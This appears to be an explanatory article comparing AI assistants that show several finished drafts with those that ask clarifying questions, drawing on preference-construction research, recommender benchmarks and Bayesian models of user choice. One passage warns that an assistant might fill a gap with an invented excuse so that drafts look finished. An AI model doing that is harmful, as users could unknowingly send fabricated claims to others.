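# Offering several drafts instead of asking clarifying questions

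## What does an assistant do when it shows drafts instead of asking?

Requests to an AI assistant often leave out something the result depends on. The assistant can guess, ask the user what they want, or produce several finished versions and let the user pick one or reject them all. The last method is called generate-and-select. Interface designers were using it in the 1990s, and image generators have since made it widely known.

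Suppose a user types, "Write a message to a colleague saying I can't come to their wedding." The message's purpose is clear, but the user hasn't said whether it should be formal or warm, or whether it should give a reason.

The assistant might guess, and write a formal note with no reason in it. Tix (2024) reports in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* that chat models at the time mostly did this, working with whatever the user had typed unless someone prompted them to ask questions. The user may like the note or edit it. If they send it because it is good enough, nobody finds out that a better message was available.

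The assistant might instead ask, "Formal or warm? Do you want to give a reason?" These are clarifying questions, which the assistant asks before producing the output, about something the request left open. A reply such as "Warm, no reason" is a stated answer, meaning what a user says about a preference when asked, whether in words, on a scale or by ticking an option. The assistant still has to turn "warm" into sentences, and its idea of warmth may differ from the user's.

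Or the assistant skips the questions and writes the messages. Two open points with two settings each make four combinations:

| Draft | Tone | Reason | Text | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Formal | No | Thank you for the invitation. I regret that I cannot attend, and I wish you both every happiness. | 5 |
| B | Formal | Yes | Thank you for the invitation. I regret that I cannot attend because of (reason). I wish you both every happiness. | 2 |
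| C | Warm | No | I was so happy to get your invitation! Sadly I can't make it, but I want to see every photo. | 9 |
| D | Warm | Yes | I was so happy to get your invitation! Sadly I can't make it because of (reason), but I want to see every photo. | 6 |

Each row is a draft, or "variant", which is one complete candidate output. A draft can also be an image or code. The choice set is all the drafts the user sees together. The last column gives each draft's utility, a number for how good an output is for a given user. These numbers are made up for a user who likes warmth and would rather not explain. Another user would have different utilities, and the assistant cannot see either user's.

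If this user picks C, the assistant receives comparative feedback, which is information the user gives by preferring one concrete output to another. Assuming the user was paying attention, the assistant learns that C is worth at least as much to them as A, B and D. It does not learn the value of 9 or how much less D is worth.

An assistant that guesses among the four at random delivers an average utility of 5.5. One that shows all four delivers 9 if the user picks well. One that asks both questions also delivers 9, provided the user answers accurately and the assistant writes what the user had in mind. Asking and showing tie under these conditions, so the case for either has to rest on the user's time and the ways an answer or a pick can go wrong, which this calculation leaves out.

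Answering a clarifying question gives the assistant information, but the user still has to wait for the message and check it. A user who picks a draft has the message right away, and the choice also tells the assistant something about what they want. However, they had to read four drafts to get it, including three they won't use.

### Unknown taste and unknown facts

None of the four drafts begins with the colleague's name, because the assistant does not know it. This is a gap of another kind. Tone is a matter of taste, and the user can settle it by looking at examples. The name is a fact. Showing drafts addressed to Anna, Ben, Chloe and David would be absurd, since the right name is almost certainly not among them and the user would learn nothing by comparing. The user has to supply it, or give the assistant access to a record that contains it. (Since September 2023 users have been able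 to let Google's assistant, now called Gemini, look things up in their Gmail, as Google's *Release Notes* (2026) record, and an old email may well hold the name.)

An assistant doesn't need to ask about every missing fact. Tix built a web tool that asked each user three questions before writing a document of about a page. In a pilot version, some questions asked for details such as the user's name or organisation. Participants saw little value in these, because they could easily have typed the details in while editing. A blank after "Dear" serves the same purpose with almost no effort. Tix then changed the prompts to make the tool's questions more thought-provoking. In the main study, users compared a document written with their answers to one written from the request alone. Over 71 requests, they preferred the version with answers 41 times and the other 25 times, with 5 undecided. The models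 were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, all long superseded, so the margin is weak evidence about current systems. The complaint about fill-in-the-blank questions depends less on the model and probably still holds.

Whether to give a reason in the wedding message is a matter of taste, but the reason itself is a fact that the user has to supply, so drafts B and D leave a gap for it. If the assistant filled the gap with "a family commitment" to make the drafts look finished, a user who picked D for its friendly tone could send a colleague an invented excuse. Tix's participants had recurring complaints about the documents that the models wrote from the bare request: the language was too polite or too flowery, and the text contained made-up content. Another draft in a different tone can fix the language, but it won't correct made-up content and may repeat it.

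Drafts can also reveal a fact when there are only a few possibilities and each would change the text. For example, a draft that opens with "I know I said I'd be there" would reveal whether the user had already accepted the invitation and now has to back out. Even then, a short question is usually more direct, because the user already knows the answer. With taste, the user may not know the answer until they see examples, and may even form the preference while looking at them.

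### Where the method comes from

Computer graphics provided an early and unusually clear example of showing drafts instead of asking. A rendering program turns numbers, such as the position, type and direction of each light, into a picture. The picture depends on those numbers so irregularly that users had to spend long sessions adjusting them by hand to find good settings. *Design Galleries* (Marks, Andalman and colleagues, 1997) described two existing ways for a computer to help. In inverse design, the user writes a mathematical objective and the computer searches for settings that meet it. In interactive evolution, the computer proposes pictures, the user selects some, and the computer explores further from those.

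Inverse design resembles asking a clarifying question because the user must specify the goal first. Marks and colleagues objected that people can often recognise a desirable picture when they see it but cannot state in advance, in measurable terms, what makes it desirable. Interactive evolution avoids that problem, but it becomes unusable when each picture takes a long time to compute.

Their alternative was to compute a wide range of pictures beforehand and let the user browse them. For one scene, the program generated 5,000 lights at random, kept 584 whose effects were well spread out, and rendered the full-size images in about five hours. The user saw a row of eight pictures. Clicking on one opened eight related pictures, and clicking on one of those opened eight more (8 + 64 + 512 = 584). The user only had to "recognize and select". The program needed a measure of how similar two pictures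 look, but not of how good they are.

That last property is why the idea carries over to taste in writing. But the builder of a design gallery decided by hand which numbers could vary, while an assistant writing a wedding message has to work out for itself that the tone and the reason can vary. If the user would have liked to propose a lunch to celebrate, and no draft mentions one, picking C will not reveal it.

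Recommender systems, which suggest products or places, added a way for users to respond to an example without accepting it. Entree, a restaurant guide that Robin Burke and colleagues developed in the 1990s, showed a diner a restaurant and offered critiques such as "cheaper" or "quieter", each of which led to another restaurant. With this kind of feedback, users say how the next suggestion should differ from the one they see. In July 2023, Google brought the same approach to chat by giving Bard, later renamed Gemini, buttons to make a response simpler, longer, shorter, more professional or more casual.

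Google's Smart Reply brought the method to everyday writing in 2015. It showed three short replies under an incoming email, and users could tap one to insert it in their answer. Each reply was only a few words long, so reading all three took hardly any time, but reading three full letters would take longer.

### Products in late 2026

This practice is most settled in image generators. ASLA's *Variation and Upscale Functions in Midjourney* (2024), a beginner's guide for landscape architects, describes how Midjourney answers one prompt with a grid of four pictures. Below the grid, one button lets the user reject all four and get a new set, and four other buttons each produce variations on one picture while keeping its style. In the guide's example, two of the pictures show much the same idea, with three sheds at the left in the background. A third makes a large red barn the focal point, and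 the last has a yellow cabin on the right.

Grids may be getting larger. Midjourney has a "Draft Mode" for quick, low-resolution images. Crosley reports in *AI Image Generation* that Midjourney promises 24 images per prompt for its two newest model versions, on the website only, in its article on the mode as revised on 27 July 2026. Crosley adds that a Midjourney compatibility chart still marked the mode as unsupported for those versions, and advises testing it before relying on it. Larger grids are plausible anyway because images are getting faster to make. In *V8 Alpha*, the announcement of an early version of its eighth model, Midjourney claimed that generation had become about five times faster. Users can instead choose a conversational mode through a button next to the prompt bar, according to Midjourney's *Creating on Web*.

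Google's Bard chatbot offered alternative drafts from its early weeks, and in April 2023 Google made them more distinct from one another. In September 2023, Bard also began occasionally showing two drafts side by side and asking which the user preferred. Google said this feedback was for improving Bard, so the user's choice helped future versions at least as much as it helped with the current request. The drafts often gave users little to choose between. Gizmodo tested them after Bard was renamed Gemini in February 2024 and found that they "may not be hugely different" from the first response.

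It is unclear whether Gemini users still get drafts. Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, a help page online in August 2026, still explains how to open them, for "some prompts" and only for the latest response. The page also mentions Gemini 3 Pro, so someone edited it after that model came out in November 2025 and left the instructions in place. Yet Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, online in April 2026, does not mention drafts and describes only a button that produces a new response and arrows for moving between versions. Google announced no withdrawal in its release notes up to 29 July 2026, but this is weak evidence that drafts remain, because companies use such notes mainly to advertise additions. At the least, the feature seems to have shrunk. Regenerating is a poorer substitute than it looks, since users see the second version only after being dissatisfied with the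 first.

Chat may also be an awkward place to compare texts. Reza, Dushniku and colleagues (2023) argued in *ABScribe* that a chat log buries earlier versions, and built an editor that stores several variants of a passage at the same spot in the document, so the writer can switch between them by moving the mouse. Twelve writers compared it with a text editor that had a GPT-4 chat assistant, and rated the workload 1.2 standard deviations lower with the new editor. That is a large effect from a very small group, and the study tested how to display variants, not whether they work better than questions. Tix's exit survey is slightly more relevant to that comparison. In it, 78 per cent of 65 users agreed that they liked getting two options to pick between, but all of them had answered questions first, and none had been given just one draft for comparison.

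In June 2025 OpenAI gave Codex, its coding agent (a system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf), an option to produce several solutions to one task, from which the developer picks. Much of the difference between two pieces of code is in correctness, which tests can check without relying on the developer's taste. Choosing a web page layout depends more on taste, as with the wedding message. Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini, released in August 2025, pursues several lines of thought at once inside the model, but producing them reveals nothing about the user unless the user gets to choose among the results.

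Agent tools have made asking easier too. In October 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained a panel that interrupts a task with multiple-choice questions, which the developer can answer with a keystroke or two. A month later, Google began testing a "visual layout" in Gemini, which answers a request such as a three-day trip to Rome with photographs and interactive modules that prompt the user for feedback. A question panel can also show a preview next to each option, so the user answers a question and compares drafts at the same time.

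## Can users answer questions about preferences they have not yet formed?

In the wedding example, asking two questions served the user as well as showing four drafts, provided the user answered accurately. The main argument for drafts attacks that proviso:

1. A clarifying question helps only if the user already has the preference and can put it into words.
2. People form some preferences only when they see examples.
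3. So an assistant that relies on questions alone will miss those preferences.

The first premise covers two different problems. Suppose Maria reads "I want to see every photo" and knows at once that it is too gushing, although she could never have described the right amount of warmth. Marks and colleagues built their picture browser for people like her. Tom has no view about gushing messages until he reads one. The two cases look much the same from the outside, but the draft brings out a preference Maria already had, while it helps to create Tom's, a process psychologists call preference construction.

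Tom may also answer the question before he has formed a preference. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that users sometimes gave answers about things they did not feel strongly about, and warns that a system can then fit too closely to a weak signal. This is arguably worse than "I don't know", because an answer like "formal" looks firm and gives the assistant no reason to look further. People describing their ideal result may also combine qualities that rarely occur together.

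This conclusion rules out only relying on questions alone when users have not yet formed a preference. It leaves open whether drafts work better than questions when users already have one. It also doesn't require whole drafts, since a single sample sentence is an example too.

### Where the idea of constructed preferences comes from

Economic theory traditionally assumed that a person's ranking of options does not depend on how somebody asks for it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review from 1995, tells how psychologists came to reject this. One of the experiments took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

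| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

The long shot and the safer bet are both worth nine chips on average. When people had to choose one, they split about evenly. When they had to name their lowest selling price for each, about 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people choosing pay more attention to the odds.

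The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the work with the stated aim of discrediting it, but the reversals persisted. Later experiments found that about 90 per cent of the reversals occurred because the two methods of asking produced different answers, and about 10 per cent because people had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Slovic concluded that people facing such decisions build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) made the same case for shopping, arguing that consumers can process only so much information, so they often lack well-defined preferences and construct them with whatever strategy suits the task.

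This research supports the argument for drafts less directly than people tend to assume. The gamblers in the casino readily named a price for every bet without needing to see an example first. The experiments establish that people's answers depend on how they are asked, and asking them to choose is one way of asking. In another study that Slovic describes, 67 per cent of respondents choosing between two road-safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their numbers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The proposed explanation is that people give extra weight to the most important attribute when they choose. Someone picking between drafts might likewise give extra weight to tone and overlook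 length. So if stated answers are suspect because people construct their preferences when asked, their choices between drafts are suspect too.

The theory also has a limited range. Slovic applied it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Preference reversals disappeared in market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Itamar Simonson objected in 2008 that the field had focused on how people construct preferences and neglected the inherent preferences they already have. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a response to him, proposes studying both. Someone who declines invitations every week probably has a settled way of doing it, which a clarifying question would reveal.

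### Search, experience and credence features

An assistant needs something more practical than "preferences are constructed": it needs to know which ones it can ask about. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, propose an answer called COPREF, a model of how users form preferences during a conversation. It borrows three labels from information economics, where they describe whether a buyer can judge a quality before buying, only after use, or not even then. In COPREF they describe what a user needs before having a preference about some feature of the result:

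| Kind of feature | What the user needs | In clothing | In the wedding message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A question is enough | Type of garment | Whether to give a reason |
| Experience | An example | Embroidery | How much enthusiasm is too much |
| Credence | An explanation | Certification as free of toxins | Whether custom calls for a gift as well as a note |

The wedding column is only an example, and which kind a preference belongs to varies from person to person. A keen knitter can say which neckline she wants, while someone else has to look at a few before choosing.

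In the model, the user starts with a small set of preferences. On each turn, the assistant can ask a question, show an item or explain something. If the action suits the kind of feature it concerns, the user gains a preference about that feature and can mention it from then on. If the assistant asks about an experience feature, the user can't answer and the set doesn't change. At the end, the user judges the assistant's suggestions only by the preferences in the set.

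To check that real people behave roughly like this, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater with the help of an AI agent. Everyone got the same ten questions, about price, gender, style, belt or tie, shoulders, collar, placement of graphics, material, colour and neckline. They could type an answer, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for examples saw items that differed in the feature in question, and those who asked for an explanation got a short one written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. After seeing either, they could state a preference or say they didn't care.

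None of the 25 participants answered all ten questions without help. Participants went on to state a preference in 85 per cent of cases where they asked for examples and 75 per cent of cases where they asked for an explanation.

This study is the most direct evidence for the second premise, but it is small. Its participants were recruited by word of mouth, most were probably under 30, and only seven called themselves very familiar with sweaters. The form listed "show me examples" as a possible reply, which made asking for help very easy, so some of those who asked might have been able to answer without it. Any preference they typed afterwards counted as a success, whether or not they would have kept to it in a shop. No comparison group got the same question again without examples. People readily answer questions they have no strong feelings about, so some of the 85 per cent might have typed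 something anyway.

After looking at the examples, the participants answered the question in words rather than picking a sweater. So the study supports using examples to help people answer, but provides little evidence about whether picking an example can replace answering.

### What happens when questions stop working

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, COSHOP, to test how well language models serve users of this kind. It has 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues: clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads. Each simulated user represents a real customer, and the target is the last item the customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, writes the user's replies and is given only the preferences the user has formed so far.

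The assistant under test gets up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches a catalogue of about 26,000 to 39,000 items and recommends five. The simulated user picks one, and the team succeeds if that item is the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when it was given every preference at the start. In conversation, gpt-5.2 succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time when questions could reveal the user's preference on every feature, and 27.7 per cent when some features needed an example or an explanation. The lower figure is an average of 56 per cent for clothes, 21 for films and 6 for books.

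Even when users could answer every question, gpt-5.2 missed the target in 43 per cent of cases, so unanswerable questions explain only part of the loss. With the harder users, it ended 37 per cent of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm what people had already said. The smaller and older gpt-4.1-mini typically used all five turns and did better, averaging about 36 per cent.

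The models typically showed five to eight examples per conversation, but they described them badly, tending to repeat the features the user had already named. When a user asked for more detail, gpt-4.1-mini gave nothing new in 35 per cent of its conversations. Saracay and colleagues therefore replaced the models' descriptions with automatic ones that listed every feature. With gpt-4.1-mini, users then formed 61 per cent of their possible preferences instead of 44, and the success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. For clothes, the share of preferences formed reached 73 per cent. Search and experience features make up about 75 per cent of the total there, so the descriptions had let users form nearly all the preferences that don't need an explanation. No model offered explanations without being asked.

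An example helps when it makes the user notice something new. A written draft has an advantage over a shop item because the user can see details such as exclamation marks directly, without relying on the assistant's description.

All five models in the benchmark have since been superseded, so its figures shouldn't be taken to show what assistants can do in late 2026. Saracay and colleagues released a software package with instructions for testing a new model, but it has no table of results for newer ones. Its simulated user runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 by default, so new scores may not be directly comparable with the published ones.

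### How much the simulation assumes

COSHOP assumes the second premise, so it cannot confirm it. Its simulated users are programmed not to answer questions about experience features. The fall from 57.0 to 27.7 per cent measures how much worse an assistant would perform if real people behaved this way, and how poorly the models adapted. Evidence on whether people do behave this way has to come from the sweater study and others like it.

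The benchmark probably makes questions look worse than they are because of how it classifies features. For each feature, it compares how often a customer bought items with a certain value, such as red, with how common that value is in the catalogue. If the customer bought red unusually often, colour counts as a search feature. If they bought red about as often as the catalogue would predict, colour counts as an experience feature. If they rarely bought red, or red itself is rare, colour counts as a credence feature. But a customer who buys red only as often as predicted may still be able to say whether they want red today. Price is a search feature for only 14 of the 100 clothing customers, and the presence of a hood for only two, although most shoppers can say what they want to spend and whether they want a hood without seeing examples.

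Simulated users also form the correct preference about a feature as soon as they see it mentioned once, so a longer description can only help them. A typical target garment has about 37 listed features and a typical film about 88, and a real person offered several such lists would skim them. The ten-point gain from complete descriptions is therefore closer to a best case than a prediction for real users.

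COPREF users also never change their minds, but the evidence on whether constructed preferences last is mixed. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one study in which they lasted for years and another in which they faded within minutes. A preference that lasts ten minutes is good enough for a message the user sends right away, but it would be a mistake for an assistant to store it and apply it to every later message.

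The more basic problem with these rules is that every simulated user has a target fixed in advance, and the score depends on finding it. This fits Maria, who had a preference but couldn't express it, but not Tom, who forms his preference during the conversation and so has no hidden answer to score against. A benchmark built this way tests the discovery of existing preferences, even when its makers call it preference construction.

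### Evidence from writing

A shop has a fixed stock, but an assistant can write a fifth draft if the first four disappoint. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from writing itself. It applies much the same argument to stories, articles and drawings, and explicitly models the discovery of preferences rather than their construction. Its simulated users have preferences arranged from vague to specific. One of them wants "a unique tone" for a personal essay, but doesn't yet know that this means a tone that is personal but composed, or more specifically, one that reveals a lot about the writer while staying emotionally restrained. This user can't answer if the assistant asks "What type of unique tone?", but begins to see what they want when it writes a draft that is far too personal.

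In this simulation, though, a question can succeed if it names the right option. "Should it be personal but composed?" works where the open question fails. Similarly, simulated users in *AcCoRD* (2026), a newer benchmark, withhold some preferences while the assistant discusses the general category and reveal them once it mentions the specific value. In COPREF, by contrast, no question can unlock an experience feature. The simulations therefore differ on how much a well-put question can do, and nobody has settled this with real users.

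The case for offering drafts depends largely on this disagreement. Three named options are quicker to read than three full messages, so the case is weaker if naming the options is enough. Naming is probably enough for a V-neck, which looks roughly as people expect. It is less likely to be enough for "warm but restrained", since two people can agree on those words and want quite different letters.

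Experiments by Kim and colleagues give weak support for offering concrete options. The researchers instructed two small models to help users discover what they want. Llama-3.1-8B responded mostly with clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its discovery score for drawings fell from 45.6 to 40.0 per cent. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its score for creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. The two results come from different models on different tasks, and the simulation penalises open questions by design.

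Real people gave a less tidy result. Kim and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B. The share who rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10 was as follows:

| Version | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 80% |
| Instructed to help users explore | 72% |
| Trained to help users explore | 84% |

If the groups were equal in size, the trained model beat the unmodified one by one participant. The unmodified model, which almost always wrote one version and kept revising it in the simulations, did better than the model instructed to explore, which participants said wasted time before getting started. Some found the trained model's options "overwhelming". Both exploring models could mix questions with options, so the study can't show whether people liked the questions or the options.

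Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal of preference, over sessions of about 15 minutes. This offers some support for the assumption that preferences stay stable. But the count would not include writers who came to want something because the model had suggested it and then stuck with it.

The closest match to judging drafts is a study of software developers who graded the output of language models. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that developers kept changing their criteria while grading, and that reading the outputs helped them refine those criteria. The paper calls this criteria drift and compares it to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes their students make. The developers had a professional interest in saying precisely what they wanted, but they could not say all of it before reading the outputs. The study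 is two years old, but newer models have probably not overturned it, because the finding is about people.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed the same habit but questioned whether the evaluators had discovered a standard they really held or were reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. Shankar and colleagues themselves noted that criteria depend on the specific outputs, so changing the model can change what people ask for. If all the warm drafts of the wedding message contain exclamation marks, Tom may conclude that he dislikes warm messages, even though a warm message without exclamation marks would have suited him.

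## What does the choice of a draft reveal?

The assistant can misread Tom too, because it sees only which drafts he rejected, not whether the exclamation marks or the warmth put him off. To infer which features mattered, it needs a belief about what kinds of users there are and an assumption about how each kind chooses, which it combines using Bayes' rule.

### From a pick to a belief about the user

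In the wedding message example, suppose there are four types of user, one for each combination of tone and reason, which the assistant considers equally likely. For simplicity, a draft's utility is the number of attributes on which it matches the user's type (0, 1 or 2). The assistant shows draft A (formal, no reason) and draft D (warm, with a reason).

An assumption about how likely each type is to pick each draft, mistakes included, is a response model. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, describe two. In the error-free model, users always pick the draft with the highest utility. In the logit model, also known as the softmax rule, they pick better drafts more often, but not always:

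P(user picks draft i) = exp(uᵢ / s) ÷ [exp(u₁ / s) + exp(u₂ / s) + … + exp(uₖ / s)]

Here uᵢ is the utility of draft i to this user, k is the number of drafts, and s is a scale that sets how noisy the choices are. Users almost always pick the draft with the highest utility when s is close to zero, and pick almost at random when it is very large.

With s = 1, a user who wants a warm message with a reason picks D with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 0.88. A user who wants the opposite on both attributes picks D with probability 0.12. The other two types match each draft on one attribute, so they pick D with probability 0.5.

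Suppose the user picks D. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier belief in each type by that type's chance of picking D, then divides by the total (0.5) so that the new beliefs add up to 1:

| User's type | Belief before | Chance of picking D | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, reason | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.220 | 0.44 |
| Warm, no reason | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Formal, reason | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
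| Formal, no reason | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.06 |

The probability that the user wants warmth is now 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.69, up from 0.50. The probability that they want to give a reason is also 0.69.

### How much is one pick worth?

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a pick reveals. One bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Telling four equally likely types apart takes two bits. After the pick, the remaining uncertainty (the sum of −p log₂ p over the updated probabilities of the four types) is about 1.76 bits, so the pick provided about 0.24 bits.

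Without errors, an answer to "Formal or warm?" yields 1 bit, while a pick from all four drafts yields 2 bits, which is all there is to learn here. But the user has to read four messages to make that pick.

Comparing 0.24 with 1 puts the pair at a disadvantage, because it assumes a noisy pick but a perfect answer. The table below treats them alike. For the noisy answer, it assumes that the true reply has a utility of 1 and the false one 0, with the same scale of 1. "Expected matches" is the average utility of the best draft the assistant can deliver afterwards, and it would be 1 if the assistant learned nothing.

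| What the user does | Bits, no errors | Bits, with noise | Expected matches, no errors | Expected matches, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks between A and D | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| Answers "Formal or warm?" | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| Picks from all four drafts | 2.00 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 1.46 |

With noise, the pair reveals more than the question. For the two types with a clear favourite, A and D differ by two points of utility, and users are less likely to choose wrongly when the difference is large. If the noise scale is halved to 0.5, the question again reveals slightly more, 0.47 bits against 0.44. The ranking therefore depends on how noisy real answers and picks are, which only experiments can settle. A scale of 1 is probably too pessimistic for short messages, since it implies that users pick their ideal draft out of four only 53 per cent of the time.

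The number of bits a reply yields is also an imperfect guide to how much it helps the user. Without errors, the pick between A and D yields half as many bits as the answer about tone, yet both raise the expected matches from 1 to 1.5. This gain of 0.5 is the value of information, the expected improvement in the final output from learning the user's reply first. Vendrov and colleagues prefer to choose questions by this value rather than by bits, because often only a small part of what a system could learn affects its decision.

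### Features that vary together

The probabilities of "warm, no reason" and "formal, reason" both started at 0.25 and stayed there. Both types are equally likely to choose A or D, so the assistant could repeat this comparison a hundred times without telling them apart. Statisticians call attributes that vary together like this confounded.

The problem gets worse when users also differ in how much they care. Someone who values warmth at 2 and is indifferent to reasons will pick D as often as someone who values each at 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models each user as a list of weights w, one per attribute, and each pair of outputs as a list of differences d. The log-odds of picking the first output are the weighted sum of the differences, w·d, divided by a noise scale. For A and D, only the sum of the two weights enters the formula. Choices give no direct information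 about the weights along any direction in which the pairs shown do not vary.

The word "direct" leaves a way round. If the assistant knows from other people that those who like warm messages usually give reasons, then learning about tone tells it something about reasons too. It could also show A and C, which differ only in tone. An error-free pick between them yields a full bit about tone, but nothing about reasons. (Choosing which drafts to show is a problem of its own.)

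Neither remedy helps with features that are missing from the assistant's model. If the model contains only tone and reason, the assistant will mistake Tom's dislike of exclamation marks for a dislike of warmth.

### "None of these"

A pick also does not show whether the user liked the draft. The logit formula depends only on differences in utility, so adding ten points to every draft's utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. A user who loves D and finds A good can pick D just as often as one who finds D poor and A unbearable.

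A button for rejecting all the drafts fixes this in principle. Vendrov and colleagues note that in the model it is one more option with its own utility. If that utility is 1.5, users prefer the button to any draft that misses on one attribute. If users make no errors, picking A or D then reveals their type, and pressing the button shows that they belong to one of the two types that previously chose between A and D at random. The choice yields 1.5 bits on average, three times as much as without the button, and after a rejection the assistant can show B and C.

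However, this gain depends heavily on users choosing accurately. With logit noise at scale 1, the button reduces the yield from 0.24 bits to 0.16, because even a user whose ideal draft is on the screen presses the button about a third of the time. People who want to finish may also accept a mediocre draft, and the assistant will then treat it as a good one.

### Options the user never considered

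The calculation also assumes that the assistant knows what the user was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. A cheaper bag with more peanuts was on the shelf, but she never noticed it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

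The assistant knows which drafts it showed but not which ones the user read, so drafts are less safe than they seem. Suppose a user who wants a warm message with a reason reads only drafts A and B, which are both formal, and picks B because it gives a reason. The choice is no evidence about tone, but an assistant that assumes an error-free choice from all four drafts will be certain that the user wants a formal message. Under the logit rule, the assistant would give "formal" a probability of 0.73 when it should have stayed at 0.50.

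Freedman and colleagues measured such errors with simulated people who demonstrated routes across small grids containing lava. The robot inferred what each person wanted, sometimes with a wrong list of the routes the person had considered. The researchers compared its performance with that of a robot given the right list. The median loss was zero in every category of error. The average loss was 0.23 when the person had overlooked the best route but the robot's list included every route they considered, as in the wedding example, and 2.06 when the person was also considering routes missing from the robot's list.

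A "least bad" choice can mislead a learner completely. In one example, a person had only two routes to choose from, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had even less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that an assistant unsure which options a person considered should assume too many rather than too few. This is good advice in one respect, because users may be comparing the drafts with a message they could write themselves, and a "none of these" button adds that option to the list. It is bad advice about unread drafts, because the assistant is already likely to assume that the user considered more than they did. An assistant would do better to count only the drafts the user opened or, as Freedman and colleagues also propose,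 to check with the user. Their experiments used grids with only a few features and simulated people who always chose the best route they considered, so the sizes of the losses they found don't carry over to drafts.

### What edits and reasons add

Suppose the user picks D and then deletes the reason. The assistant learns that they prefer C to D, which differ in only one attribute. If the deletion was deliberate, only the two "no reason" types remain, with beliefs of 0.25 and 0.06. Rescaling these to add up to 1 raises the belief in "warm" from 0.69 to 0.81. It rises even though the user didn't change the tone, because they didn't pick D for its reason and so probably picked it for its warmth.

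Parts that the user leaves alone are harder to interpret. Freedman and colleagues treat a correction as a choice from all the corrections the person could have made, but nobody can list every possible correction to a letter. A user who leaves an exclamation mark may like it, or may think removing it isn't worth the effort. A response model for edits therefore has to account for the effort of editing.

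Users can also say why they picked a draft. "It's friendlier" shows that a user chose it for its tone rather than the reason it gives. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) collected such explanations in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. Twenty participants each judged the same 600 pairs of app screens, and 13 of them later explained their choices on the 106 pairs that had divided the group most. The explanations revealed differences that a single pick would hide. For example, two participants both leaned towards screens with images, but one stressed readability and the other visual polish.

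Writing reasons takes longer than choosing, though. The original judgements took participants 2.5 to 4 hours, or 15 to 24 seconds per pair. The written reasons took 3.5 to 5 hours, or two to three minutes per pair, although participants may have spent some of that time re-examining difficult pairs. A reason is also a stated answer, so people may make one up to explain an instinctive choice. Participants could revise their choices while writing, and they kept 93 per cent of them.

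### How many choices does it take to learn a user's taste?

One pick between two wedding messages reveals little, but an assistant that remembers picks can add them up. *PReF*, the method in Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, does this by assuming that tastes are combinations of a few shared ingredients. A user's utility for a response is

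u = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λⱼφⱼ

where each φ scores the response on some quality and each λ is the weight that this user gives it. The system first learns the φ functions from many users' choices. One of them turned out to resemble "informal versus formal". A new user then only has to reveal their weights, which the system estimates with the logit rule, choosing each new pair to test the weights it is least sure of. In simulations, 15 pairs chosen in this way taught it as much as more than 40 random ones.

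Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared two responses to 30 prompts. The system learned from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's standard one 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). GPT-4o has long been superseded, and a newer model's standard response might be harder to beat. The result is still encouraging because the φ functions came from simulated users and worked on real ones.

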